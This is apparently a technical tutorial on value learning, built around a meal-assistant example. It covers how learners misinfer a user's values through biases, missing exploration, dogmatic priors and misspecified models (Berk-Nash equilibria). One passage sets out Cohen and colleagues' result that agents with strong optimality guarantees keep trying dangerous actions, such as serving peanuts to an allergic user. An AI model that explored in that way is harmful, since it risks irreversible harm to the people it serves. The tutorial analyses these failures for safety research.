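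| Hypothesis | Healthy meals ordered a week ahead | Healthy meals chosen on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Values healthy meals (v = +1), with a pull of −1.405 on the spot | 73.1% | 40% |
| Mildly prefers snacks (v = −0.405), with no pull | 40% | 40% |
| Mildly prefers snacks (v = −0.405), with a pull of +1.405 when ordering ahead | 73.1% | 40% |

Advance orders rule out a user with the same tastes and no pull in either context, but they cannot distinguish temptation on the spot from virtue in advance. Each additional context adds one observed rate and one unknown pull, so the unknowns always outnumber the rates by one. To determine v, the designer has to assume the pull in at least one context or some relation between the pulls.

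### Whether to assume that some choices express values

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a mistake and observation alone cannot establish them. The main argument for making one is that the learner otherwise has only its prior to rely on. People often agree about one another's preferences and irrationality, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

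There are also reasons to trust choices made in advance, since the user has time to think and no snack within reach, and may later regret having given in. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) notes that people typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up, they sometimes take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. A person with a constant discount factor would not switch.

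However, the switch does not show which choice was the mistake. Someone ordering lunch a week ahead doesn't know how tired or hungry they will be, and may order for the person they would like to be. If the virtue explanation is true and the designer has excluded it, the assistant becomes wrongly certain that v = +1. Its predictions are still right in both contexts, so the designer can't detect the error from those choices.

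Asking the user helps only if the learner knows how answers relate to values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, that some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument, and that the order of questions affects how people describe their values.

A designer can avoid some of this risk by assigning a probability to the assumption that advance choices express values, instead of treating it as certain. If the assistant assigns 80% to temptation on the spot and 20% to virtue in advance, those probabilities will never change, but they may be good enough for the decision at hand. The two explanations involve the same values as before, so the assistant still stocks healthy food whenever the probability of temptation is above 29%.

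Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls either way, but her decision procedure differs, so anyone who could read it would know what she wants. With a human brain, though, we would first have to find out which processes represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour.

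### Attempts to learn biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested how well a learner can infer values with weaker assumptions. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some of these people gave too much weight to immediate rewards, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also chose somewhat randomly.

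The researchers assumed that each person plans in the same way on similar grids. This assumption does not rule out the sign-reversed explanation, so they tried two ways of adding to it. In one, the learner was given the person's rewards on 7,000 grids and had to infer them on another 1,000. In the other, it was given no rewards but started from a network trained to plan optimally, on the assumption that people plan almost optimally.

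They scored each learner by the true reward an agent would earn by planning with the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum. The learner with some known rewards averaged 90%, and the one with the near-optimal start averaged about 86%. With the same kind of network, a learner that assumed noisy rationality averaged 80%, and one that assumed perfect rationality averaged 67%. Learning the bias therefore helped, but the network was an imperfect planner. A learner that used an exact planner and assumed near-perfect rationality beat both bias-learning versions on every kind of person without noise, including the biased ones, but did far worse on most of the noisy ones.

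Without the near-optimal start, the second version's score fell to about 3%, which means it had learned almost nothing useful about what the person wanted. Yet when the simulated person was optimal, it correctly predicted 72% of moves on grids with new walls, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start.

More recent work specifies the possible biases by hand. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Bayesian inference to estimate both what language models prefer in repeated games and how they make decisions. The decision model covers how heavily a system discounts the future, how precisely it chooses, how often it plans only one step ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat itself and how often it lapses. Some of these affect behavior in distinctive ways. For example, a tendency to repeat makes each choice depend on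 the previous move. But a constant bias towards one action would look just like a preference for it, as it does with the meal assistant.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies biases in how people perceive results. The observer sees a user's choices but not their outcomes. Suppose one café serves a good lunch 80% of the time and another 50%, but the user misremembers a quarter of the good lunches as bad. The user then learns from apparent success rates of 60% and 37.5%, and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose cafés really have those rates. In simulations of such biases, classifiers given up to 800 choices did no better than guessing.

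Intervening can reveal confirmation bias, where people discount bad results from an option they already believe in. If the observer makes the favoured option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up while a biased user carries on. In one simulation, 16 forced failures were enough to classify users correctly about 95% of the time when both types were equally common. The bias was extreme, with affected users mistaking at least 99% of failures for successes, and weaker biases are harder to detect. Forced failures would reveal nothing about the user who misremembers good lunches. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real users and argue that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that users have agreed to, using counter-evidence that users can check.

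## Check whether the learner's own actions hide the evidence

A learner that acts as well as watches chooses much of its own data, so it may never take an action whose result would show that its hypothesis about a person's values is false. This can happen even when joint realizability holds and the true and false hypotheses predict different results for some available action.

### A service the assistant never offers

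Suppose the meal assistant's usual service is worth 0.5 a day to its user. It could instead offer a new service, which is worth 1 a day if the user wants it and 0 otherwise. The user does want it, but the assistant's prior probability for that hypothesis is only 0.2. Offering the new service for one day would reveal whether the user wants it.

A short-sighted assistant that considers only today's value expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 from the new service and 0.5 from the usual one, so it provides the usual service. Both hypotheses predict that this will be worth 0.5, so the result doesn't change their odds, and the assistant makes the same choice the next day. Its probability for the truth stays at 0.2 forever, and the user loses 0.5 a day. Ville's bound doesn't rule this out, because it limits only how far that probability can fall.

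The assistant is in a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed for games in 1993. A single agent is in one when its action is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything it observes as a result of that action. Its beliefs about actions it never takes can still be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo connect the concept to the economist Frank Hahn's 1973 view that equilibrium requires that new data no longer lead anyone to revise their theory. They stress that an agent with a correct model can end up in such an equilibrium because some events never generate data.

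This problem differs from the one in the last section, where the temptation and taste hypotheses agreed about every choice the assistant could observe on the spot. The two hypotheses about the new service disagree completely about the result of a trial, but that result is off-path.

### How patience changes the decision

A patient assistant may accept a bad day to learn something useful for later. Let γ be its discount factor per day, and express the worth of each plan as a weighted daily average, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ each day. Providing the usual service forever is worth 0.5. Trying the new service for a day and then keeping whichever is better is worth

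0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0 + γ × 0.5) = 0.2 + 0.4γ

If the user wants the new service, the assistant gets a reward of 1 every day. If not, it loses the first day's reward and then returns to the usual service. The trial is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is at least 0.75. At 0.75, the weight on future rewards halves every 2.4 days, so even a fairly impatient assistant would find out what the user wants.

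Now suppose the assistant thinks an unwanted trial would cost 10, perhaps because the user would be furious. The trial day then contributes −10 instead of 0 under the false hypothesis, and the threshold rises to about 0.988. The weight on future rewards now has to take about 58 days to halve. For a feared loss of L, the condition is

γ ≥ 1 − 0.1/(0.4 + 0.8L)

An assistant with a discount factor of 0.99 runs the trial only if the feared loss is at most 12. For any discount factor below 1, a large enough feared loss prevents the trial.

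In this example, the user wants the service, so the loss would never have occurred. But the assistant's refusal isn't irrational. If its probabilities are well calibrated, four out of five users about whom it holds these beliefs would be furious, while for the fifth the mistake becomes permanent.

### Incomplete learning in bandits

The trial above answers the question in a day, but real results are noisy. Economists and computer scientists model these problems as multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. Each arm pays out at an unknown rate, and the player learns about an arm only by pulling it.

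In 1974, Michael Rothschild modelled a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on price. He treated its choice of price as a bandit problem, with one arm for each price. Even a shop that experiments optimally can, with positive probability, settle on the wrong price forever. In 1988, David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer showed that, in a much broader class of problems, an agent's beliefs converge, but possibly to a mistaken belief that leads the agent to choose an uninformative action. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) describes incorrect beliefs due to a lack of experimentation as a hallmark of research on both bandits and self-confirming equilibria.

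Bad luck can create such beliefs in an agent that started out willing to experiment. Suppose a day of the new service is worth 1 if it pleases the user and 0 if it doesn't. The service pleases the user on 80% of days if the user wants it, and on 20% of days otherwise. A short-sighted assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 that the user wants the new service, so it tries it. If the first day goes badly, that probability falls to 0.27, and the assistant returns to the usual service and never tries the new one again.

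More generally, this assistant gives up as soon as bad days outnumber good ones. For a user who wants the new service, the chance that this ever happens is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. So a quarter of the users who want the service lose it permanently, even though the assistant's hypotheses include the truth and its behaviour model is right.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) defines incomplete learning as a positive probability that a player chooses the best arm only finitely often. It proves that short-sighted players fail in a stronger sense, choosing the best arm only a few times or never. The results cover Bayesian players whose prior matches the process that sets the payout rates.

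A martingale argument shows why a correct prior doesn't prevent this. Suppose the assistant expects the usual service to please the user 60% of the time and the new one 40%, but is unsure of both rates. Let D be its estimate for the usual service minus its estimate for the new one, so D starts at 0.2.

1. While the assistant keeps providing the usual service, its current D is also its best guess of what D will be later, so D is a martingale under its prior.
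2. The assistant switches only when D falls to zero or below.
3. D can never exceed 1. If q is the probability that the assistant never switches, the average final value of D is therefore at most q.
4. That average equals the starting value of 0.2, so q is at least 0.2.

The assistant therefore has at least a 20% chance of never trying the new service. If its prior allows the new service to be better than the usual one, whatever the usual one's rate, then in some of those cases the user would have preferred the new service.

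Patience makes such failures less common but doesn't eliminate them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that also fits a user whose tastes change. The usual service is again worth 0.5 a day. The new one is worth 0 until some unknown day, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that day never coming and 1/4 to it having already come, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later days. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trial on the first day is worth 0.5875, more than the usual service's 0.5, so the agent should explore. But if it tries on day 100 and fails, its probability that the new service will never be wanted rises to 102/103. Any later trial is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying and never finds out if the user starts wanting the service on day 1,000.

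### Dogmatic priors

A prior can also discourage exploration from the start. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment. The paper proves that a suitable prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, however bad, as long as the agent expects that policy to earn more than some small amount ε. Such a prior still gives positive probability to every computable environment, including the true one if it is computable.

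They call this a dogmatic prior. It combines an ordinary prior over all environments with one special environment, which behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever departs from that policy, the special environment gives it a reward of 0 forever. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the worth of a plan is a weighted average of them, as in the new-service example. The proof then takes three steps:

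1. While the agent obeys, the special environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so their odds never change. The construction gives the special environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior ε/(1 + ε).
2. Disobeying is worth 0 in the special environment and at most 1 under the ordinary prior. Its expected worth is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
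3. Obeying is worth more than ε by assumption, so the agent obeys and never tests the threat.

With ε = 0.1, the agent gives the threat a probability of about 91%, and disobeying is worth at most 0.091. If the policy is to provide the usual service forever, which is worth 0.5, no amount of experience with that service will lead the agent to try anything else. The agent departs from the policy only if the policy's expected worth falls to 0.091 or less. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to sets of environments that don't contain the agent's own overall forecast as a hypothesis. It pairs each environment with a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent obeys but punishes disobedience, and gives the copy a much higher prior probability.

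Leike and Hutter point out that the agent still learns to predict the consequences of its own policy. For example, if a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly. The agent learns to expect an average reward of about 1/3 per bit, but never tries guessing at random, which would average 1/2.

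An agent that cares only about its next reward is an exception, and succeeds at this prediction task. Another exception is the class of Markov decision processes in which every state remains reachable from every other. In that class, a Bayesian agent's policy approaches the optimal one if the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. Many convergence proofs assume this kind of reachability, known as ergodicity, so readers should check whether the learner's real setting allows it to undo every mistake.

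The result is more worrying if someone might actually use such a prior. Leike and Hutter constructed it to fail and consider it unnatural. However, there is no agreed standard for what makes a universal prior natural, and the bias can look small. For a prior based on program length, ε = 0.1 corresponds to making ordinary environments only about four bits longer to describe. A well-meaning designer could also build something similar by giving an assistant a strong prior belief that any action its user hasn't approved will be disastrous.

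### Several agents with a grain of truth

A user and an assistant can also confirm each other's mistakes. Suppose the user never asks for the new service because they think the assistant can't provide it, and the assistant never offers it because it thinks the user doesn't want it. Neither then sees any evidence against their belief.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies embedded agents in such situations. These agents treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. If each agent's prior contains a grain of truth, and no agent rules out any of its own actions in advance, the agents approach a subjective equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs and correctly predicts what actually happens.

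This guarantees much less than it seems to. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any true environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective equilibrium. The proof again relies on agents that expect terrible results from actions they never take, and it does not show that a sensible prior would produce such beliefs.

They also give a less contrived example, in which two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent cares only about the current round. It assigns prior probability α to the other agent being an exact copy of itself, and 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same distribution as its own. An agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a copy would do,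 so in this example it cooperates once it thinks the other agent is more likely than not to be a copy.

If α is below one half, both agents start by defecting. Their identical moves are evidence that they are copies, but two unrelated agents that always answer defection with defection would make the same moves. Suppose such policies have a combined prior probability of 0.25. The probability that the agents are copies then approaches α/(α + 0.25(1 − α)). With α = 0.3, the limit is 0.63, so both agents eventually start cooperating and never stop. With α = 0.15, the limit is 0.41, so they defect forever and get a worse outcome, even though their prior also includes the truth.

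Kalai and Lehrer's more favourable result, that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, applies to ordinary agents, which don't treat their own choices as evidence in this way. It also requires players to know their own rewards and see every move. Players who have to learn their rewards can keep mistaken beliefs about the rewards for actions they haven't tried. A value learner is in this position because it is trying to learn the user's reward.

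### Forcing the learner to explore

One fix is to make the learner sometimes try actions that don't look best. Thompson sampling does this by drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior, acting for a while as if it were true, and then drawing again. In the new-service example, the assistant has a 20% chance of drawing the true hypothesis each time, so on average it first offers the service on the fifth draw. The chance that it still hasn't offered it after 20 draws is about 1%.

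Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove a guarantee for this method. If the learner has a finite or countable list of environments and gives the true one positive probability, the expected difference in value between its policy and the best policy tends to zero. The true environment's posterior probability doesn't go to zero, so the learner keeps drawing it and trying the policy that is best in it. Any environment that wrongly predicts a better result loses probability once the learner has tested the prediction. The theorem even covers dogmatic priors, because they too give the true environment positive probability.

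The theorem concerns the gap from the learner's current situation onward, so a learner that has caused irreversible damage counts as optimal if nothing it could do now would improve matters. Leike and colleagues need recoverability and conditions on discounting to show that the learner's average loss per step since the beginning also tends to zero. Recoverability means that even after following the worst possible policy, the learner can switch to the best one and recover most of the lost value. This is very demanding with a constant discount factor, because the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery over time.

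Neither guarantee includes a rate of convergence. In Leike and colleagues' version, the learner follows each sampled hypothesis long enough to cover most of the discounted future. With a daily discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 5%, this takes 29 days. If only the true hypothesis recommends the necessary trial, and its prior probability is one in a million, the learner would take about 79,000 years on average to run that trial.

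Following one hypothesis for so long also increases the loss from exploration. An assistant that wrongly draws "the user wants the new service" would provide it for 29 days, at a loss of 14.5. Drawing a new hypothesis every day would limit the loss to 0.5 and would still work here, because one day is enough to learn whether the user wants the service. But some environments reveal a reward only to a learner that follows the same plan for several steps.

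Exploration can be wasteful even in a safe environment. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one familiar option gives almost the maximum reward, exactly one of many others gives the maximum, and the rest give nothing. If the familiar option gives 0.99 out of 1 and there are 100 others, an agent that stays with it for 100 rounds forgoes a total reward of 1. Thompson sampling tries about half of the others before it finds the best one, forgoing about 50. If the user's tastes may change on any future day, as in Cohen and colleagues' example, a Thompson sampler whose prior allows for this never stops checking. It will eventually notice a change, but it will also keep occasionally offering the new service to a user who never wants it.

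Exploration can also help when only some of the decision-makers do it. Banihashem and colleagues consider customers who choose in turn between two products, each after seeing all earlier results. If even a small fraction of them are optimists, who judge each product by the top of its plausible range, everyone else benefits from what they discover. Differences between situations can sometimes replace deliberate exploration. In some bandit problems with varied circumstances, a player who never deliberately explores still does well, because different arms look best at different times. The proofs require strong assumptions, including that rewards depend linearly on the circumstances. For the meal assistant, it might be enough that the usual service occasionally closes, if the assistant then offers the new one.

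All of this assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is correct. If they are all wrong, the learner may keep following a bad policy even if it explores, as the next section explains.

### When exploration causes permanent harm

Cohen and colleagues prove that strong guarantees of eventual optimality are dangerous in themselves. They consider an agent whose policy is certain to approach the best available one in every computable environment, and they assume that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. Then any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent stops getting recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

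Suppose the meal assistant is such an agent, its user is severely allergic to peanuts, and the event is a fatal reaction. The proof first shows that the assistant must keep serving peanuts as long as it has the opportunity:

1. Suppose it served peanuts only finitely many times and then stopped.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the assistant has seen, but gives maximal reward forever after one more serving.
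3. In that environment, an assistant that never serves peanuts again never approaches the best policy. This contradicts the guarantee, so the assistant must serve them again.

If each serving has at least a 1% chance of causing a fatal reaction, the user's chance of surviving 500 servings is below 1%, and it tends to zero as servings continue. The user eventually dies unless the assistant loses the ability to serve peanuts, for instance because someone locks them away. In Cohen and colleagues' example, the event is the agent's destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or what they call incapacitated, meaning so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

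They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time. They add that all the main exploration methods with such guarantees, including Thompson sampling over every computable environment, also tend to try everything.

The argument depends on the prior containing an enormous range of hypotheses. An assistant with only two hypotheses about one new service has no reason to serve peanuts, because serving them has no benefit under either hypothesis. A designer can therefore make exploration safer by excluding hypotheses in which dangerous actions lead to great rewards. But each exclusion gives the designer less reason to believe that the prior contains the true hypothesis, and the designer needs to know in advance which actions are dangerous.

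A more cautious rule brings back the original problem. Bengio and colleagues' cautious agent never offers the new service if one of its plausible theories predicts that doing so will cause serious harm, so it never gets evidence against that theory. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring when the risk is too high, but then we should not expect a proof that the agent finds the best policy.

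### What asking can replace

A question can often provide the same information as a trial without the danger. Suppose the assistant can ask whether the user wants the new service, the user answers truthfully, and the interruption costs c. There is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes, which would improve every day from then on by 0.5. The expected gain is therefore 0.1 a day, and asking is worthwhile if

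c ≤ 0.1/(1 − γ)

A short-sighted assistant asks the question when asking lowers its payoff by at most 0.1, and an assistant with a discount factor of 0.9 asks when it lowers its payoff by at most 1. The possible loss of 10 from an unwanted service no longer matters, because the assistant never provides one. At the same discount factor, that possible loss would have ruled out a trial.

But the assistant can fall into the same trap if it thinks asking carries a large penalty. Suppose an assistant with a discount factor of 0.9 believes that the penalty for interrupting is 2, when it is really 0.05 because this user would hardly mind. The assistant never asks, so it learns neither what the user wants nor how little the user minds being asked. A low prior has a similar effect. If the assistant assigns only a 1% probability to the user wanting the service, the question is worth at most 0.05, and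 the assistant won't ask if the penalty is any higher. An assistant that considers hundreds of unlikely wishes one by one may therefore never ask about any of them, even though the user probably has a few. A single open question about what is missing could be worth asking even when none of the specific questions are.

The answer also has to be reliable enough to change what the assistant does. If the user's answers are right only 80% of the time, a yes raises the probability that they want the new service from 0.2 to 0.5. At 0.5, the new service is worth exactly as much as the usual one, so a short-sighted assistant gains nothing from asking a single question. A more patient assistant could follow up a yes with a trial. Some users can't answer accurately because they have never tried anything like the new service, and for them a trial may be the only way to find out.

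Cohen and colleagues propose having a person do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes lets a human mentor choose the action, more often when it expects to learn more from the result. If its prior includes both the true environment and the mentor's true policy, then under some further conditions it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. In a small 2020 simulation with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the agents that explored for themselves.

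This guarantee is safer because it is weaker. If the mentor never tries the new service, Mentee may never learn that the user wants it, but it will still have matched the mentor. Cohen and colleagues describe a stronger result by Kosoy for fully observable environments with finitely many states. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total loss stays finite, even though the agent only takes actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state.

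Mentee's guarantee also doesn't account for the demands on the mentor's time. If the designer makes the agent weigh the burden of each request against its expected benefit, the agent may stop asking while it is still wrong, and the proof no longer applies. The designer can avoid this by requiring some questions on a fixed schedule, regardless of how useful the agent expects them to be, but the user then has to answer questions that usually turn out to be unnecessary.

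## Find where a learner with a wrong model settles: Berk-Nash equilibria

A value learner can have a wrong behaviour model and also choose the actions that produce its data. Berk's theorem identifies the hypotheses that best fit a given stream of user choices. But when the learner acts on its beliefs, it influences what the user chooses, so the stream depends on those beliefs. An action may produce data that a false hypothesis fits best, and the same action may be optimal under that hypothesis, so the learner repeats it.

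### The definition

Esponda and Pouzo defined the steady states of this process in 2016 and named them Berk-Nash equilibria. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the learner takes action a. To measure how badly a hypothesis θ fits, take its KL divergence from the true results of each action, and weight it by how often the learner takes that action:

K(σ, θ) = sum over all actions a of σ(a) × KL(a, θ)

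The pattern of behaviour σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

- Every action that the learner takes under σ is optimal given the belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses for which K(σ, θ) is as small as possible.

An action that the learner never takes has a weight of zero, so its results have no influence on which hypotheses fit best.

To find the equilibria for a particular learner:

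1. Fix one action and work out the true distribution of its results.
2. Find the best-fit hypotheses for that distribution.
3. Work out which actions are optimal for a learner that believes those hypotheses.
4. If the action from step 1 is among them, it is an equilibrium. Repeat for the other actions.
5. Look for mixtures of actions whose best-fit hypotheses leave the learner indifferent between them.

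With finitely many actions and results, Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one equilibrium exists, though it may be a mixture. Their proof does not cover learners with an isolated hypothesis that rules out a result that can happen, and such learners may have no equilibrium.

The definition resembles that of a self-confirming equilibrium, but it allows the learner to be wrong about results that it sees every day.

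| | Self-confirming equilibrium | Berk-Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Optimal given the learner's beliefs | Optimal given the learner's beliefs |
| Beliefs about what the learner observes | Right | The best fit among its hypotheses, which may be wrong |
| Beliefs about untried actions | May be wrong | May be wrong |
| Source of the error | Missing data | Wrong hypotheses, sometimes with missing data as well |
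| Effect of trying other actions | Reveals the error | May leave the learner with the same error |

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if one of the learner's hypotheses correctly predicts the results of every action, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming equilibrium. If the best-fit hypotheses also agree about every action, including untried ones, a single learner in equilibrium takes the best action available.

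### An assistant that sets the default meal

Suppose the meal assistant sets a default each day, which the user gets unless they change it. The user values healthy meals, so v = +1. They pick the healthy meal 80% of the time when it is the default and 30% of the time when the snack is.

The assistant wrongly assumes that defaults do not affect choice. Its hypothesis v = +1 predicts that the user will choose healthy meals 73.1% of the time, whatever the default, and v = −1 predicts 26.9%. To save the user trouble, the assistant sets the default it thinks the user is more likely to keep, which is the healthy meal when it considers v = +1 more likely and the snack when it considers v = −1 more likely.

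| Default | Healthy meals picked | KL divergence of v = +1 | KL divergence of v = −1 | Default that the best fit recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 80% | 0.013 | 0.613 | Healthy |
| Snack | 30% | 0.402 | 0.002 | Snack |

Both defaults are equilibria. The assistant becomes certain of the true value under the healthy default and of the false value under the snack default, where the user eats a healthy meal on only 30% of days.

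The assistant has little reason to suspect a problem in the snack equilibrium, because it expects the user to keep the default 73.1% of the time and the user keeps it 70% of the time. Its predictions are less accurate in the healthy equilibrium, where the user keeps the default 80% of the time. Allowing v to be any number would not remove the trap, because the best fit under the snack default would be v = −0.847, which exactly predicts the 30% rate at which the user switches away from the default.

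### How often the assistant ends up wrong

If the assistant starts from even odds, chance determines which equilibrium it reaches. Each healthy meal still adds 1 to the log-odds of v = +1, and each snack subtracts 1. Suppose the assistant uses the healthy default when the log-odds are exactly 0. The chance that it ends up certain of the wrong value then follows from a standard result about gambler's ruin: if a walk moves one step in its favoured direction with probability p and one step back otherwise, the chance that it ever gets one step behind its starting point is (1 − p)/p.

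1. At log-odds of 0 or more, the assistant uses the healthy default, so the log-odds rise with probability 0.8. The chance that they ever fall from 0 to −1 is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.
2. At −1 or less, it uses the snack default, so the log-odds fall with probability 0.7. The chance that they ever climb from −1 back to 0 is 0.3/0.7 = 3/7.
3. Let w be the chance that a run starting at 0 ends in certainty that the user prefers snacks. Such a run must first reach −1. From there it either never returns, with probability 4/7, or returns to 0 and starts again. So w = 1/4 × (4/7 + 3/7 × w).
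4. The solution is w = 4/25, or 16%.

If the assistant uses the snack default at even odds instead, the run starts on the other side of the boundary. The equation becomes w = 4/7 + 3/7 × 1/4 × w, which gives w = 16/25, or 64%, so this arbitrary choice of how to break ties quadruples the risk.

The first meal matters just as much. If ties go to the healthy default, a user who starts with a healthy meal has a 4% chance of ending up with an assistant that is certain they prefer snacks, compared with 64% for a user who happens to start with a snack.

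The prior also has a lasting effect here, whereas it only delayed the wrong conclusion when the assistant just observed the tempted user. If the assistant starts with log-odds of 3, or about 95% confidence in the true value, the chance that it ends up wrong drops to 0.25%. If it starts equally confident in the false value, the chance is 93%. A strong prior is therefore a good safeguard only if the designer already has a good idea of what the user values.

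### Why modest exploration fails

In the earlier example of the service the assistant never offered, one trial was enough to correct its belief. Trying the healthy default is much less useful here. It produces evidence that defaults matter, but none of the assistant's hypotheses allows for that, so the assistant only adds the day's choice to its running count.

Suppose the learner believes that the user prefers snacks but still uses the healthy default on a share e of days. The user then picks healthy meals at a rate of 0.3 + 0.5e. The log-odds rise on average only if this rate is above one half, so e must be above 40%. If e is 10%, the user picks healthy meals only 35% of the time, and the log-odds still fall by an average of 0.3 a day.

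That amount of exploration only reduces the share of runs that end with the wrong belief from 16% to 13%. If the assistant also tries the snack default on 10% of the days when it believes the user prefers healthy meals, the share rises to 19%, because those trials produce misleading evidence. Setting the default by coin toss every day would work, since the user would pick healthy meals 55% of the time, but this requires far more than occasional exploration.

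Thompson sampling does not remove the trap either. If the assistant draws a new hypothesis from its posterior each day, it uses the healthy default with the same probability that it gives to v = +1. Once that probability is below 40%, the log-odds fall on average and the assistant explores less and less. A more patient assistant also would not experiment, because it believes that the user's choice is equally informative under both defaults and so expects to gain nothing from trying the other one.

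### Partly right models

An assistant that knows defaults matter can still fall into the same trap if it underestimates their effect. Suppose a healthy default adds d to v in the behaviour model and a snack default subtracts d. The change from 30% to 80% corresponds to a d of about 1.12. An assistant that assumes half that effect expects healthy meals 61% of the time under the snack default if v = +1, and 17% of the time if v = −1. The observed rate of 30% fits v = −1 better, so the snack default remains an equilibrium. It stops being one only when the assistant assumes more than about 82% of the real effect.

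*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) gives a similar example about effort. A worker succeeds at a task 8% of the time with no effort, 50% with some effort and 90% with high effort. Effort is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one half. The worker knows that effort helps, but thinks that going from none to high adds only 33 percentage points, and is unsure of their skill. If they make no effort, they see the 8% success rate and conclude that they have little skill. They then expect high effort to succeed only 42% of the time, so they never try. High effort is also an equilibrium, and it is the better one.

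A learner can also create misleading evidence by choosing when to act. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, an instructor praises or criticises students, although neither affects their next performance. Students usually do better after an unusually bad performance and worse after an unusually good one. If the instructor criticises the worse half and praises the better half, the criticised students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average and the praised ones decline by the same amount. An instructor who doesn't allow for this regression to the mean concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. In equilibrium, the instructor criticises even some students who did better than average, and an instructor who minds being unfair less criticises more students.

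A wrong model can still lead to the right action. Esponda and Pouzo consider two people who misunderstand a progressive income tax, under which the rate rises with income. One thinks all income is taxed at the same rate and infers that rate from their average tax rate. This average is lower than the rate on additional income, so this person works too much. The other also assumes a constant rate on additional income, but allows for a fixed amount added to or subtracted from the tax. This person's best fit has the right rate around their current income, so they choose the right amount of work. Both models are wrong about the tax schedule as a whole, so someone judging a learner needs to know whether its best fit is right about the comparison that determines the action.

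### Which equilibria can last

The definition identifies where a learner could settle, but not whether it will. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour has a positive probability of settling on a strategy, that strategy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They add small random changes to each action's payoff to prevent sudden jumps in behaviour when the learner is nearly indifferent between actions.

Fudenberg and colleagues drop the random changes and allow the learner any degree of patience. They assume that there are finitely many actions and possible results, and that the learner's prior puts enough probability near each of its hypotheses. They prove that if actions converge, meaning that the learner takes the same action from some point on, that action must be a uniform Berk-Nash equilibrium. This is stricter than an ordinary Berk-Nash equilibrium when several hypotheses fit equally well,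 because the action must be optimal under each of them (or, if some of them make identical predictions for that action, under some belief about those).

Their example of why ties matter is a seller choosing a whole-number price from 3 to 7. The most each customer would pay is spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy, while the seller's hypotheses predict 37.5% and 62.5%, so the two hypotheses fit equally badly. A price of 5 is the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, because it is optimal if the range is 2 to 10. But the seller's beliefs keep shifting, as the meal assistant's did when its two hypotheses fitted equally well. A run of customers who don't buy eventually makes the seller confident in the lower range, under which 4 is the best price, so the price never settles.

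An equilibrium is uniformly strict if its action is the only optimal one for every belief over the hypotheses tied for best fit. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the uniformly strict equilibria are exactly the strongly stable ones. Strong stability means that, for any probability below 100%, a learner will settle on the equilibrium action with at least that probability if its initial beliefs are concentrated enough on the best-fit hypotheses. Under a weaker definition of stability, some other equilibria can also be stable.

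Both of the meal assistant's equilibria, the healthy default and the snack default, are uniformly strict and therefore stable. An assistant that starts 88% sure of the true value has a 99% chance of settling on the healthy default. For the same chance of settling on the snack default, it must start about 99.8% sure of the false value.

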